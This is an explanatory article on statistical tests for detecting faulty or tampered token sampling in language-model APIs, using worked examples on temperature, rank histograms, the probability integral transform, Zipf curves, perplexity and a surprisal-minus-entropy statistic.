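# Statistical Tests for Detecting Manipulated Sampling in Language Models

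## How does a language model pick its words, and what counts as manipulating the choice?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. A separate, much smaller program called the sampler then draws one piece at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. If the sampler is faulty, or if someone has tampered with it, the text no longer follows the model's probabilities. Statistical tests for manipulated sampling are used to detect this from the text itself.

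This is a practical problem because few people run large models on their own machines. Most send prompts to a provider and have to trust that the text they get back came from the advertised model, run in the advertised way. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a paper on verifying the output of language models, points out that providers also want to catch their own bugs before users do. Its example of what can go wrong is Kimi K2, a model developed by Moonshot AI and served by several companies. When Moonshot compared those companies' versions with a reference version, some reached only 61 to 72% similarity on a coarse measure of how the model calls external tools.

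### From scores to a token

The pieces of text are tokens: short words, fragments of longer words, punctuation marks. A model has a fixed vocabulary of them, usually tens of thousands or more. At each step it computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary, called a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. Most samplers also divide the logits by a number T, the temperature, before doing so:

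$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/T)}$$

where $u_i$ is the logit of token $i$.

If a vocabulary has only four tokens, A, B, C and D, with logits 2.303, 1.792, 1.099 and 0, their exponentials at temperature 1 are 10, 6, 3 and 1. These add up to 20, so the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. At temperature 0.7, the probabilities are about 0.589, 0.284, 0.105 and 0.022. The tokens stay in the same order, but the odds of A against D rise from 10:1 to about 27:1. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution. Temperature zero conventionally means always choosing the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

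Samplers usually cut off the least probable candidates as well. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) explains that the tail of the distribution holds tens of thousands of tokens, each very improbable. Together they have enough probability that a sampler drawing from the whole distribution picks one fairly often, and the text drifts into incoherence. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. With k = 2, the example becomes 0.625 for A and 0.375 for B. The number of reasonable continuations varies from one to hundreds, so a fixed k is sometimes too large and sometimes too small. Holtzman and colleagues therefore proposed top-p (or nucleus) sampling, which keeps the smallest set of top candidates whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, the example keeps A, B and C (0.95 in total)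 and drops D. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, typically uses a p of 0.99 or 0.999.

The order of these operations matters. With p set to 0.85, a sampler that truncates first and then applies a temperature of 0.7 keeps C, because A and B together have a probability of only 0.8. If it applies the temperature first, A and B together have 0.873, so it removes C. Karvonen and colleagues describe samplers of both kinds, so a checker who knows the settings but assumes the wrong order could mistake a legitimately sampled C for an impossible token.

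In the simplest method, the sampler lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1. At temperature 1, A occupies the stretch from 0 to 0.5, B from 0.5 to 0.8, C from 0.8 to 0.95, and D the rest. The sampler then generates a random number between 0 and 1, with each value equally likely, and picks the token whose stretch contains it. A draw of 0.55 gives B. At temperature 0.7, A's stretch extends to 0.589, so the same draw gives A. Many current systems use the Gumbel-max trick, which gives each token the same probability as the first method but runs faster on graphics processors. It divides each logit by the temperature, adds a separate random number from the Gumbel distribution to each result, and picks the token with the largest total. In both methods, the random numbers come from a deterministic algorithm that starts from a seed, so the same seed and the same probabilities always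 give the same token.

A production sampler does more than this. *SonicSampler* (Ponnusamy, Sahni and colleagues, 2026) lists the operations its sampler has to support, with settings that can differ between requests. Besides temperature, top-k and top-p, these include penalties on tokens that have already occurred, constraints that force the output to fit a formal grammar, and a step that checks tokens drafted in advance, usually by a smaller and faster model. The list also includes logit bias, which lets the caller favour or suppress particular tokens. In the interface that Microsoft documents, the caller supplies a value between −100 and 100 for a token, and the software adds it to that token's logit before sampling. Values near the extremes ban the token or force it. All of these operations are legitimate when the caller has asked for them or the provider has declared them.

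### What a manipulation can change

A manipulated sampler is one whose choices do not follow the declared model and settings, whether through a fault or by intent. It is useful to sort manipulations by their effect on the probabilities, because that largely determines which tests can detect them. The table shows several changes applied to the running example.

| What changes | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
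| Nothing (declared settings, temperature 1) | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 0.589 | 0.284 | 0.105 | 0.022 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 0.479 | 0.301 | 0.160 | 0.059 |
| B and D favoured as a group (1 added to each logit) | 0.312 | 0.509 | 0.094 | 0.085 |
| A removed | 0 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Only the random numbers | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 |

Like a wrong temperature, a different model changes every probability. The provider may have substituted a smaller model, or compressed the declared one by storing its numbers with fewer bits (quantization), which saves memory and computation. The sampler then works correctly but draws from the wrong probabilities. Because a checker compares the text with the declared model, the effect looks the same as manipulated sampling.

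Favouring a group of words leaves a different pattern. The combined probability of B and D rises from 0.35 to 0.59, but the ratio of B to D stays at 6 to 1 and the ratio of A to C stays at 10 to 3. Only the balance between the group and the other words changes. A checker who does not know which words are in the group must search a very large number of possible groups.

A change can also affect a single token. The sampler might never pick one particular candidate, or the change might alter one choice at one position in the text. Karvonen and colleagues simulated something close to the second case with a faulty sampler that, in 1% of steps, ignored the model's probabilities and picked at random among the top k tokens. With k = 2, none of the four probabilities in the example moves by more than 0.002 when averaged over many steps.

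The last row is correct, though it looks like a mistake. If someone replaces the random numbers with others that are also spread evenly between 0 and 1, every token still comes up as often as it should. The replacement only changes which of the equally legitimate texts appears.

A compromised software component anywhere between the model's output and the finished text could cause any of these changes.

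### Faults that look the same

An ordinary bug could do the same. The best-documented case is in Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), which explains why Claude's answers got worse for some users in August and early September of that year. Two of the three bugs involved how tokens were chosen, while the other sent requests to the wrong servers.

On 25 August Anthropic deployed a misconfiguration to servers running on Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely occur in the context. As a result, some users who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic rolled the change back on 2 September.

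The other sampling bug was older and stranger. In December 2024 engineers had noticed that the TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. Two parts of the computation worked at different numerical precision and could disagree about which token was on top, and the top token then vanished from consideration. The engineers put in a workaround. In late August 2025 they rewrote the sampling code, believed that they had fixed the root cause, and removed the workaround. It had been hiding a deeper fault in a fast, approximate routine for finding the top k tokens, which for certain batch sizes and model configurations returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the fault came and went depending on whether debugging tools were switched on. (Karvonen and colleagues blame the dropped top token for the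 Thai characters as well. Anthropic attributes those to the separate misconfiguration.)

In the example, the row "A removed" represents losing the top token. Deliberately banning A would produce exactly the same row, so no amount of text could distinguish an accidental loss from a deliberate ban. Anthropic states that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, and its technical history is detailed and plausible, but the evidence for that history is in code and deployment records. The company writes that its regular evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. This is a reason to examine the choice of tokens directly rather than the quality of the answers.

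Even a bug-free sampler does not reproduce its own output exactly. Computers round when they add, so the order of the additions slightly changes the result, and that order depends on the hardware and on how many other requests the server is handling. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment at Thinking Machines Lab in which one prompt, run 1,000 times through Qwen-3-235B with greedy decoding, gave 80 different outputs. For one of their own models, they found that switching to another reputable software package changed the results about as much as one form of compression did. They treated that change as too large to count as noise, but they say that users must decide for themselves how much variation to tolerate.

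### Watermarks, or declared changes

Some providers change the sampling for a good reason. *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units* (2026) defines a watermark as the result of sampling with a secret key so that the key leaves a statistical trace in the text. Anyone with the key can later compute a score and recognise the text as machine-written.

*Signature filtering* (2026) describes two common designs, which correspond to two rows of the table. In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' design, the software randomly splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list at each step, and the sampler favours green tokens. A group of words therefore gains share, but the group changes at each step. In Kuditipudi and colleagues' design, the probabilities stay the same and the key determines the random numbers.

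A checker who has not been told about a green-list watermark would be right to report that the text does not follow the model's probabilities. The watermark differs from manipulation only in that the provider has declared it, so the declared settings used to test a text have to include it.

### What the checker holds

How much a checker can detect depends on what they have access to. With only the text, they can count repeated phrases or notice Thai characters in an English answer. But text alone is weak evidence of manipulation, because a human author or a model with unmanipulated sampling can also produce repetitive text.

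A checker can do much more with a reference model, a trusted copy of the declared model. The checker feeds it the prompt and the finished text and records the probability it assigns to each token the sampler chose. This is faster than generating the text because the computer can process all positions in parallel; Karvonen and colleagues put the speedup at three to five times. The checker needs the model's weights, the learned numbers that define it, and the exact prompt, because each probability depends on all the text before it. If the developer keeps the weights private, only the developer can do this.

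Some providers return log probabilities along with the text, but these are at best a partial solution because they come from the same system that the checker wants to examine. This kind of access has also become less consistent. In July 2025, Microsoft listed log probabilities, temperature, top-p and logit bias as unsupported for reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering). In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum titled *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user reported that log probabilities were also unavailable for most of the GPT-5 series, though GPT-5.1 did return some values. According to OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature, top-p or top-k that the caller sends. An outsider who can neither set these values nor look them up does not know what distribution the text should follow.

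A checker can also use many responses to the same prompt to estimate how often each answer comes up and compare those frequencies with a trusted copy's, even without seeing any probabilities. The checker is in the strongest position with both the reference model and the seed, because they can then replay the draws and compare the results token by token.

### Hypotheses, false alarms and power

The reasoning has the same form whatever information the checker has. The null hypothesis is that the text came from the declared model and settings, and that any discrepancy is harmless numerical noise. The checker computes a single number from the text, called the test statistic, and flags the text if that number is beyond a threshold. The false-alarm rate is the share of honest texts that the test flags, and power is the share of manipulated texts that it flags. Karvonen and colleagues derive their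 thresholds from runs they know are honest and report how well they can detect faults at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Watermark detection often needs a much lower false-alarm rate. *Signature filtering* sets its threshold four standard deviations above the expected score for unmarked text, which nominally flags about 3 unmarked texts in 100,000.

Suppose, unrealistically, that the same four candidates appeared with the same probabilities at 100 steps in a row, and that the checker counts how often the sampler picked A. An honest sampler picks A 50 times on average, and 62 times or more in about 1% of texts, so an alarm at 62 has a false-alarm rate of about 1%. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 raises the average to 59, and the test catches only about 30% of the manipulated texts. With 400 steps and an alarm at 224, the false-alarm rate is still about 1%, but the test catches close to 90% of them.

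A test's power always refers to a particular manipulation. The test in the example looks for too many A's, but a temperature of 1.1 produces too few, so the test flags manipulated texts less often than unmanipulated ones. The absence of an alarm is therefore evidence only against manipulations the test could have detected. This will matter for a suite of six tests from 2026, none of which raised an alarm.

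## What do token ranks show?

In real text the candidates change at every step, so a checker cannot just count how often the sampler picked A. Token ranks make the steps comparable by giving the most probable candidate at each step rank 1, the next rank 2, and so on to the end of the vocabulary.

The checker runs the text through the reference model and sorts the candidate tokens at each position from most to least probable. The chosen token's rank is its place in that order, so a 500-token text gives 500 ranks. The checker then draws a histogram of the ranks, usually grouping the high ones because they can run into the tens of thousands, and compares it with a histogram for texts of the same length that the unaltered sampler produced with the same prompts and settings.

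Token ranks make some faults easy to see. At temperature zero, correctly sampled text consists almost entirely of rank-1 tokens, so a sampler that sometimes drops the most probable token, as Anthropic's did, would produce occasional rank-2 tokens. Thai characters in an English answer would normally have very large rank numbers. If the provider has declared top-k sampling with k = 40, a token at rank 41 should not occur unless rounding has swapped two almost equally probable candidates.

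A wrong temperature is harder to spot because it changes only the proportion of tokens at each rank. In the four-candidate example, lowering the temperature to 0.7 raises the share of rank-1 tokens from 50% to about 59%.

### GLTR and the detection of machine-written text

Rank histograms became known through a different problem, recognising machine-written text. *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) presented a tool that helps people do this by colouring each word according to its rank under a language model such as GPT-2. Words in the top 10 are green, the rest of the top 100 yellow, the rest of the top 1,000 red, and all others purple. The idea was that text generators of the time picked mostly from the top of the distribution, while human writers often chose words to which the model gave a low probability.

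To test it, the researchers took 50 texts from each of six sources. The three machine sources were GPT-2 at temperature 0.7, GPT-2 limited to its top 40 candidates, and the *Washington Post*'s system for writing routine sports and election reports. The human sources were children's books, *New York Times* articles and scientific abstracts. The researchers trained a simple classifier on four sources at a time and tested it on the other two. Using only the share of words in each colour, it reached an AUC of 0.87. The AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen machine text as more machine-like than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using the average probability of the words gave an AUC of 0.71, and the results varied much more between sources. Ranks computed with BERT, which had produced none of the texts, did almost as well as those from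 GPT-2, at 0.85. In a separate trial, 35 students judged texts with 54% accuracy without the colours and 72% with them.

These results do not measure how well ranks detect a manipulated sampler. Both GPT-2 sources used settings that favour the top candidates, so GLTR was partly detecting the ordinary effect of those settings. Nearly all-green text is normal from a sampler with a declared limit of 40 candidates, but it may be suspicious from one that should be drawing from the whole distribution at temperature 1. A checker can measure ranks as GLTR does, but has to compare the result with text from an unmanipulated sampler.

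### Reducing the histogram to one number

The average log-rank can serve as the test statistic. It takes the natural logarithm of each token's rank $r_t$ and averages over the $n$ tokens of the text:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln r_t$$

In the four-candidate example, the average log-rank is 0.442 for an honest sampler and 0.343 at temperature 0.7. The logarithm keeps a few rare tokens from dominating the result. In a 500-token text, a single token at rank 20,000 raises the average rank by 40 but the average log-rank by only 0.02.

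Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, compared log-rank with four other scores for telling a model's responses from those of an altered version, such as a copy of Google's Gemma-2-9b-it compressed to 4 bits. This task is much closer to checking a sampler than GLTR's was. In each of 500 trials, they drew ten prompts and generated 50 short completions per prompt from both versions. Log-rank separated the two versions more consistently than the average rank, the log-likelihood, the entropy or a ratio of log-likelihood to log-rank. The researchers used log-rank in their test for comparing many API responses.

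Like any mean, the average log-rank can stay the same while the histogram changes. If a sampler picked A in 55% of steps, B in 20%, C in 15% and D in 10%, the average log-rank would still be 0.442, although D would come up twice as often as it should.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic catches such changes because it compares the whole distributions. It is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which here give the share of tokens at a given rank or better. For temperatures 1 and 0.7 the calculation looks like this:

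| Rank | Share at this rank or better, temperature 1 | Share at this rank or better, temperature 0.7 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.589 | 0.089 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.873 | 0.073 |
| 3 | 0.950 | 0.978 | 0.028 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |

The KS statistic is therefore 0.089. For the sampler that doubles the share of D without changing the average, it is 0.05. These figures compare exact probabilities. A real text is only a sample, so it shows some gap even if nobody manipulated the sampling, and how large a gap should count as evidence of manipulation depends on the amount of text.

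### Why raw ranks mislead

The example has the same probabilities at every step, but a real model's probabilities are far more concentrated at some steps than at others. After "the United States of", nearly all the probability is on one word, while at the start of a new paragraph it may be spread over hundreds of words. The rank histogram of a text depends heavily on how many steps of each kind the text contains.

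Suppose the four candidates have probabilities of 0.95, 0.03, 0.015 and 0.005 at near-certain steps, and 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 at open steps. If half the steps are near-certain, an honest sampler picks rank 1 in 72.5% of all steps. In a text on a more predictable subject, where 80% of the steps are near-certain, the same sampler picks rank 1 in 86% of steps. The KS statistic between the two histograms is 0.135, which is larger than the 0.089 from lowering the temperature to 0.7. A checker who used the first text as the baseline for the second could easily flag an honest sampler as manipulated.

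Token ranks can also fail to reveal manipulation. If someone lowers the temperature to 0.7 and only a third of the steps in the text are near-certain, rank 1 comes up in about 72% of steps, almost exactly as in the honest baseline. The less predictable subject offsets the effect of the lower temperature.

Using the same prompts for the baseline makes this less likely but does not rule it out. Two honest answers to one prompt can diverge after a few words, and one may become a list of dates while the other becomes a story. Gehrmann and colleagues took context into account by plotting rank against the model's entropy, its average uncertainty about the next token. They found that human writers chose high-rank words more often than GPT-2 did, even where the entropy was low. They also warned that a hidden prompt changes the probabilities, so someone who has the right model but not the prompt would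 calculate different ranks.

A partial remedy is to calculate the expected histogram from the text itself. At each step, the reference model gives the probability that an honest sampler would pick the rank-1 token. The average of these probabilities is the expected share of rank-1 tokens in the text, and the same calculation works for every other rank. This removes the effect of the text's subject, but it still compares only totals, so errors at different steps can cancel out.

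### The probability integral transform

The better remedy uses the probability integral transform to put every chosen token on a common scale. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes the simplest sampling method as a lookup on the line from 0 to 1, where a random number determines the token. The transform reverses this lookup. The checker starts from the token and works out where on the line the random number could have been.

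The checker lays out the candidates at each step in order of rank, each with a stretch as long as its probability. The chosen token's stretch begins where the probabilities of all better-ranked candidates end. The checker then picks a random point inside the stretch:

$$u_t = F_t(r_t - 1) + v_t\, p_t(r_t)$$

Here $p_t(r_t)$ is the probability of the chosen token, $F_t(r_t - 1)$ is the combined probability of all candidates ranked above it, and $v_t$ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. Suppose the sampler chose C in the example. A and B together have a probability of 0.8, and C has 0.15, so C covers the interval from 0.8 to 0.95. If the checker draws $v_t = 0.4$, the value is 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.86.

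If the sampler has not been manipulated, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The sampler picks C with probability 0.15, and C's stretch is 0.15 long, so the values are no denser there than elsewhere. The same is true of every candidate at every step, whatever the probabilities. A checker can therefore pool values from steps where one token is nearly certain and steps where many are plausible, or from code and poetry, and test them all against the same uniform distribution.

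The random point is necessary because tokens are discrete. If the checker always took the upper end of the stretch, the example would produce only the values 0.5, 0.8, 0.95 and 1, and honestly sampled text would fail the test. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) likewise warns that, for forecasts of whole numbers, the values are not uniform without randomisation, even when the forecasts are ideal. Zhu and colleagues trace the randomised version to a 1996 paper by Dunn and Smyth.

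In the simple example, the transform brings no gain. At temperature 0.7, 58.9% of the values fall below 0.5 instead of 50%, and the KS statistic is again 0.089. The transform helps when the token probabilities vary from step to step. For example, in a text where half the steps are near-certain and half are open, a faulty sampler might ignore the probabilities at each step and pick ranks 1 to 4 in fixed proportions of 72.5, 16.5, 8.25 and 2.75%. A correct sampler would produce the same proportions over the whole text, so the fault does not show in the rank histogram. But at the near-certain steps, the faulty sampler picks a token other than the most likely one 27.5% of the time instead of 5%. All of those tokens get values above 0.95, so about 15% of the values in the whole text lie there instead of 5%.

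Karvonen and colleagues simulated a faulty sampler that went wrong in only 1% of steps, so it would produce a similar but much smaller surplus of high values.

The values can also show whether one choice is connected with the next. *New goodness-of-fit diagnostics for conditional discrete response models* (Kheifets and Velasco, 2017) describes a test that looks at consecutive pairs as well as single values. Under the correct model, the randomised values are independent, so if low values tend to follow low values, something is wrong even when the overall histogram is flat. For a language model, that could point to an intermittent fault or to a generator whose successive random numbers are related.

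An order other than rank can work better for testing a particular suspicion. If the checker suspects that the sampler favours B and D, they can place those two first, so that together they cover the line from 0 to 0.35. When someone adds 1 to both logits, 59% of the values fall in that stretch. The checker has to choose the order before seeing which tokens the sampler picked, so this works only for a group they already have in mind. Order also matters when looking for related random numbers. The sampler that Karvonen and colleagues describe for this kind of lookup arranges tokens by their number in the vocabulary, and sorting them by rank would obscure much of the relation between successive draws.

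### The cost of randomising

The added random numbers make the test less powerful and can give two checkers different results for the same text. The effect is strongest where the model is most certain. If a token with a probability of 0.95 is sampled, its value can lie almost anywhere between 0 and 1, and the checker's random number mostly determines where.

Kheifets and Velasco, who apply their test to the interest-rate policy of the US Federal Reserve, propose a version without random numbers. It spreads each observation evenly over its whole stretch. When the sampler picks C, the observation's contribution to the cumulative distribution is zero up to 0.8, then rises in a straight line to its full weight at 0.95. This gives the same result as repeating the randomisation infinitely often and averaging. They prove that this removes the extra variance and show in simulations that it gives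 more power. However, the usual thresholds no longer apply, because the expected size of the statistic now depends on the probabilities involved. The checker has to find the threshold by simulation, which for a language model would mean generating honest texts from the reference model.

Estimating an unknown temperature from the text under test creates a different problem. *Randomized Predictive P-values* (2017) points out that when a model is tested on the data used to fit it, the p-values cluster towards the middle of their range, making the fit look better than it is. A temperature fitted to the suspect text would similarly hide part of any manipulation, so the estimate should come from other texts.

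### Exact settings and an exact reference model

A checker can compute ranks without knowing the temperature, because dividing all logits by the same number doesn't change their order. The transform requires more information, because the checker has to add up the probabilities of every candidate above a token to find where that token's stretch begins. If an interface returns only the five most probable tokens, the checker can't do this when the sampler has picked the fortieth.

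The probabilities also have to be the ones the sampler should have used, after temperature, top-k and top-p. If an honest sampler uses a temperature of 0.7 and the checker assumes 1, C's stretch appears to run from 0.8 to 0.95 when it really runs from 0.873 to 0.978. Over enough tokens, such errors will cause a false alarm. A token that the declared settings should have removed has no stretch, so its appearance in the output is strong evidence against the sampler, provided that the settings are right and the token was not close to the cut-off.

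A checker who has the seed does not need to randomise, because they can calculate the number the sampler drew and see whether it falls in the chosen token's stretch. Small numerical differences can move the stretch's edges, so Karvonen and colleagues place a narrow bell curve around the known number and calculate how much of it lies within the stretch. A draw just outside the stretch then counts slightly against the token, and one far away counts heavily.

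Replacing the reference model with a similar one can change the results considerably. *Once a Response, Always a Response* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives log-rank results for the same 3,975 pairs of human and machine texts with different reference models. The AUC was 0.69 with Falcon-7B, 0.72 with Qwen2.5-1.5B, 0.77 with Llama-3-8B and 0.80 with Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest of these four. On another collection, Falcon-7B did better than Llama-3-8B.

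Chen and Khisti (2026), in *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen Shannon Divergence*, kept the reference model fixed and varied the source of the machine text. With GPT2-Large as the reference, log-rank scored 0.96 on text from Llama-2-13B, 0.69 on text from Gemma-7B, and 0.50, no better than chance, on text from GPT-5-Chat. The task in both papers was to separate human from machine text, so these figures cannot predict how often log-rank would catch a manipulated sampler, but they do show that a log-rank score means little unless the reader knows which model produced the ranks. With the transform, a checker who treats a closely matching model as the exact one can mistake honest text for manipulated text, because text drawn from different probabilities gives uneven values.

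### Ranking words by frequency

"Rank" also has an older meaning in the study of language. A word's frequency rank is based on how often it occurs in a large body of text, with the most common word ranked 1. Counting words this way requires no language model, whereas token rank is based on how likely a word is to come next according to a model. "The" has a frequency rank near 1 wherever it occurs, but its token rank might be 1 after "in the middle of" and several thousand after "the". Shuffling all the words of an essay would not change their frequency ranks but would greatly increase their token ranks.

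The linguist George Zipf observed that a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot generalised this to

$$f(r) = \frac{C}{(r+q)^s}$$

where $q$ flattens the curve for the commonest words, $s$ determines how steeply it falls, and $C$ sets the overall scale. With $q = 0$ and $s = 1$ the formula is Zipf's law.

Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs*, fitted this curve to text from six models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model the same 100 prompts, split equally among news, biomedicine, law, computer code and social media. The curve explained more than 94% of the variation in the logarithm of frequency in 34 of 36 fits, and it fit better than Zipf's law in 35, after a penalty for its extra parameter. The fitted values differed between models.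 With all subjects combined, $q$ ranged from 1.63 for Mistral Large to 3.69 for GPT-5.1, with a sampling error of 0.03 to 0.10 for each model. The researchers conclude that a few thousand tokens could be enough to detect that a provider has swapped one model for another.

That conclusion depends on comparing texts about the same subjects. Across individual subjects, $q$ ranged from 0.04 to 5.81, a much wider range than between models. For all but the most common words, the curve varied more with the subject than with the model. News from GPT-5.1 looked more like news from the small Qwen 2.5 7B than like code from GPT-5.1. The small sampling error comes from resampling the texts already collected, so it does not account for the variation a new set of prompts could add. A checker who sees a changed curve would first have to rule out a change in what users ask about.

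Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin also turn frequency ranks into a score for individual words. The score is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of a word's rank in a large collection of Wikipedia text to its rank in the passage. In their example, "phosphorylation" is about the 45,000th most common word in Wikipedia but the third most common in a short paragraph on biochemistry, which gives a score of nearly 14. The calculation takes a few millionths of a second per token on an ordinary processor. In tests, the score detected factual errors only a little better than chance, with an AUC of 0.585 on a collection of faulty news summaries.

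The paper suggests that a monitor could track $q$ and $s$ over time to detect a wrong temperature or a misconfigured sampler, but it does not test this. It cites work by Mikhaylovskiy that gives some reason to expect an effect, since Zipf's law held for eleven open models only within a narrow range of temperatures. It is unknown how small a change could be detected, or how much text that would require.

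Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin also state several limits of their measurements. They tokenized all the text with Llama 3.1 8B's vocabulary, so they do not know whether each model's own vocabulary would give the same values. They set the temperature to 0.7 but left top-p, top-k and repetition penalties at each provider's defaults, so some of the difference between models may come from their samplers. They covered only English and code, and they did not check whether the fitted curve works better than a plain table of word frequencies.

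## What do perplexity, entropy and repetition show?

A token's rank doesn't show how probable the token was. In the four-candidate example, the token at rank 2 has a probability of 0.3 at an open step and 0.03 at a near-certain one, but a rank histogram counts both in the same column. Perplexity and entropy use the probabilities themselves. Anyone can count repetition in the finished text without knowing the probabilities.

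### Perplexity and log-likelihood

The surprisal of a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the reference model gave it. In the example, A has a surprisal of 0.693 nats, B 1.204, C 1.897 and D 2.996. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal over a text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln p_t(x_t)\right)$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $p_t(x_t)$ its probability. If an honest sampler draws from the four candidates at every step, the average surprisal is about 1.142 nats and the perplexity about 3.13. The model is then roughly as uncertain as if it had to choose among three equally likely tokens. At temperature 0.7, the perplexity falls to 2.76.

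The log-likelihood of a text is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the whole text, which is the sum of $\ln p_t(x_t)$ over all tokens. Dividing it by the number of tokens gives the average log-likelihood, which is the expression inside the brackets above without the minus sign.

Perplexity and average log-likelihood are therefore the same measurement on two scales. A perplexity above 20 means the same as an average log-likelihood below −3.00, so if a monitoring system reports alarms on both, the second adds no evidence. The alarms can disagree if someone sets each cut-off at, say, three standard deviations from that measure's mean, because the exponential in perplexity stretches high values. This disagreement contains no information about the sampler.

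Perplexity shares the rank histogram's weakness of depending heavily on the text's subject. With the probabilities used earlier, honest sampling gives a perplexity of about 2.00 for a text where half the steps are near-certain and half are open, and 1.53 for one where 80% are near-certain. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 in the first text gives 1.74, so the change of subject moves perplexity further than the manipulation does. The two effects can also cancel, since a text with only a third of its steps near-certain has a perplexity of 2.03 at temperature 0.7, almost the same as the 2.00 from honest sampling of the first text.

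Some samplers are designed to control perplexity directly, including the one described in *Mirostat* (2020). If a provider has declared such a sampler, a baseline from ordinary sampling is the wrong comparison.

### Two kinds of entropy

A model's entropy at a step is the average surprisal to expect there if the sampler draws honestly:

$$H_t = -\sum_i p_{t,i}\ln p_{t,i}$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so it includes the tokens the sampler did not pick. At an open step of the example the entropy is 1.142 nats, and at a near-certain one 0.243. It is a property of the model's probabilities at that point in the text, and the sampler's choice at that step has no effect on it. (The choice does affect later steps, because it becomes part of the text the model reads.)

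People also use "entropy" for a measure of the finished text. They count how often each word occurs, turn the counts into shares $f_w$, and calculate $-\sum_w f_w \ln f_w$. This requires no language model, and the result can be very different from the model's entropy. Suppose a text consists of a sentence of ten different words, repeated 30 times. The entropy of its word counts is ln 10, or 2.303 nats, after the first sentence and the same after the last. The model's entropy falls towards zero, because after a few repeats the model can predict almost every word.

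Like frequency ranks, the entropy of the word counts ignores word order. It also depends on length, since the entropy of a text of $n$ words cannot exceed $\ln n$. A drop can mean that the sampler now chooses likely words too often, but it could equally come from a shorter answer or a narrower subject. From here on, "entropy" refers to the entropy of the model's next-word distribution.

### Subtracting entropy from surprisal

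A better test statistic compares the surprisal of the tokens in a text with what the model itself expected at those steps:

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\bigl(-\ln p_t(x_t) - H_t\bigr)$$

At each step, the earlier text determines each candidate's probability. An honest sampler picks candidate $i$, which has surprisal $-\ln p_i$, with probability $p_i$, so the expected surprisal is $\sum_i p_i(-\ln p_i)$, which is the entropy. The difference between surprisal and entropy therefore has an expected value of zero at every step, whatever the earlier text, and so does the average difference across steps.

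The reference model also determines how much the difference should vary. The variance at one step is

$$V_t = \sum_i p_{t,i}(\ln p_{t,i})^2 - H_t^2$$

The difference at each step has an expected value of zero given everything before it, so the differences are uncorrelated and their variances add. The standard deviation of $D$ is therefore approximately $\sqrt{\sum_t V_t}\,/\,n$.

In the example, the variance at each step is 0.359, so the standard deviation is 0.60 nats. If someone has secretly set the temperature to 0.7, the average surprisal is 1.016. The entropy stays at 1.142 because the checker calculates it at the declared temperature of 1, so $D$ is about −0.127. Over 200 tokens, the standard deviation of $D$ is $0.60/\sqrt{200}$, or 0.042, so the shift is about three standard deviations.

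An alarm set exactly three standard deviations below zero would miss about half of these texts, since half of them shift by less than the average. If the alarm is set to flag 1% of honest texts, the test catches roughly 80% of the manipulated texts at this length. Counting how often the sampler picked A catches about 57% at the same false-alarm rate. If the sampler does not cut off any candidates, a small temperature change affects the probability of a text, to a first approximation, only through $D$, so no other test of the same text has more power.

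The table applies the statistic to the manipulations described earlier. The last column gives the length at which the expected shift reaches three standard deviations.

| What changes | Average surprisal | $D$ | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.142 | 0 | – |
| A removed | 1.591 | +0.449 | 16 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 1.016 | −0.127 | 200 |
| B and D favoured | 1.261 | +0.119 | 230 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 1.176 | +0.034 | 2,800 |
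| Random choice of A or B in 1% of steps | 1.140 | −0.002 | 860,000 |
| Only the random numbers | 1.142 | 0 | never |

A negative value means the sampler picks probable tokens too often, and a positive value means it picks improbable tokens too often. The occasional fault is nearly undetectable here because A and B are both reasonable choices. At near-certain steps, where the second candidate has a probability of 0.03, detecting the same fault would take about 27,000 tokens.

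The statistic also detects the manipulation in the case where the text's subject matter masked it. The text with a third of its steps near-certain and a secret temperature of 0.7 has an average surprisal of 0.707 nats, close to the honest baseline's 0.693. But its average entropy is 0.843 nats, so $D$ is −0.136, and about 240 tokens are enough for a shift of three standard deviations.

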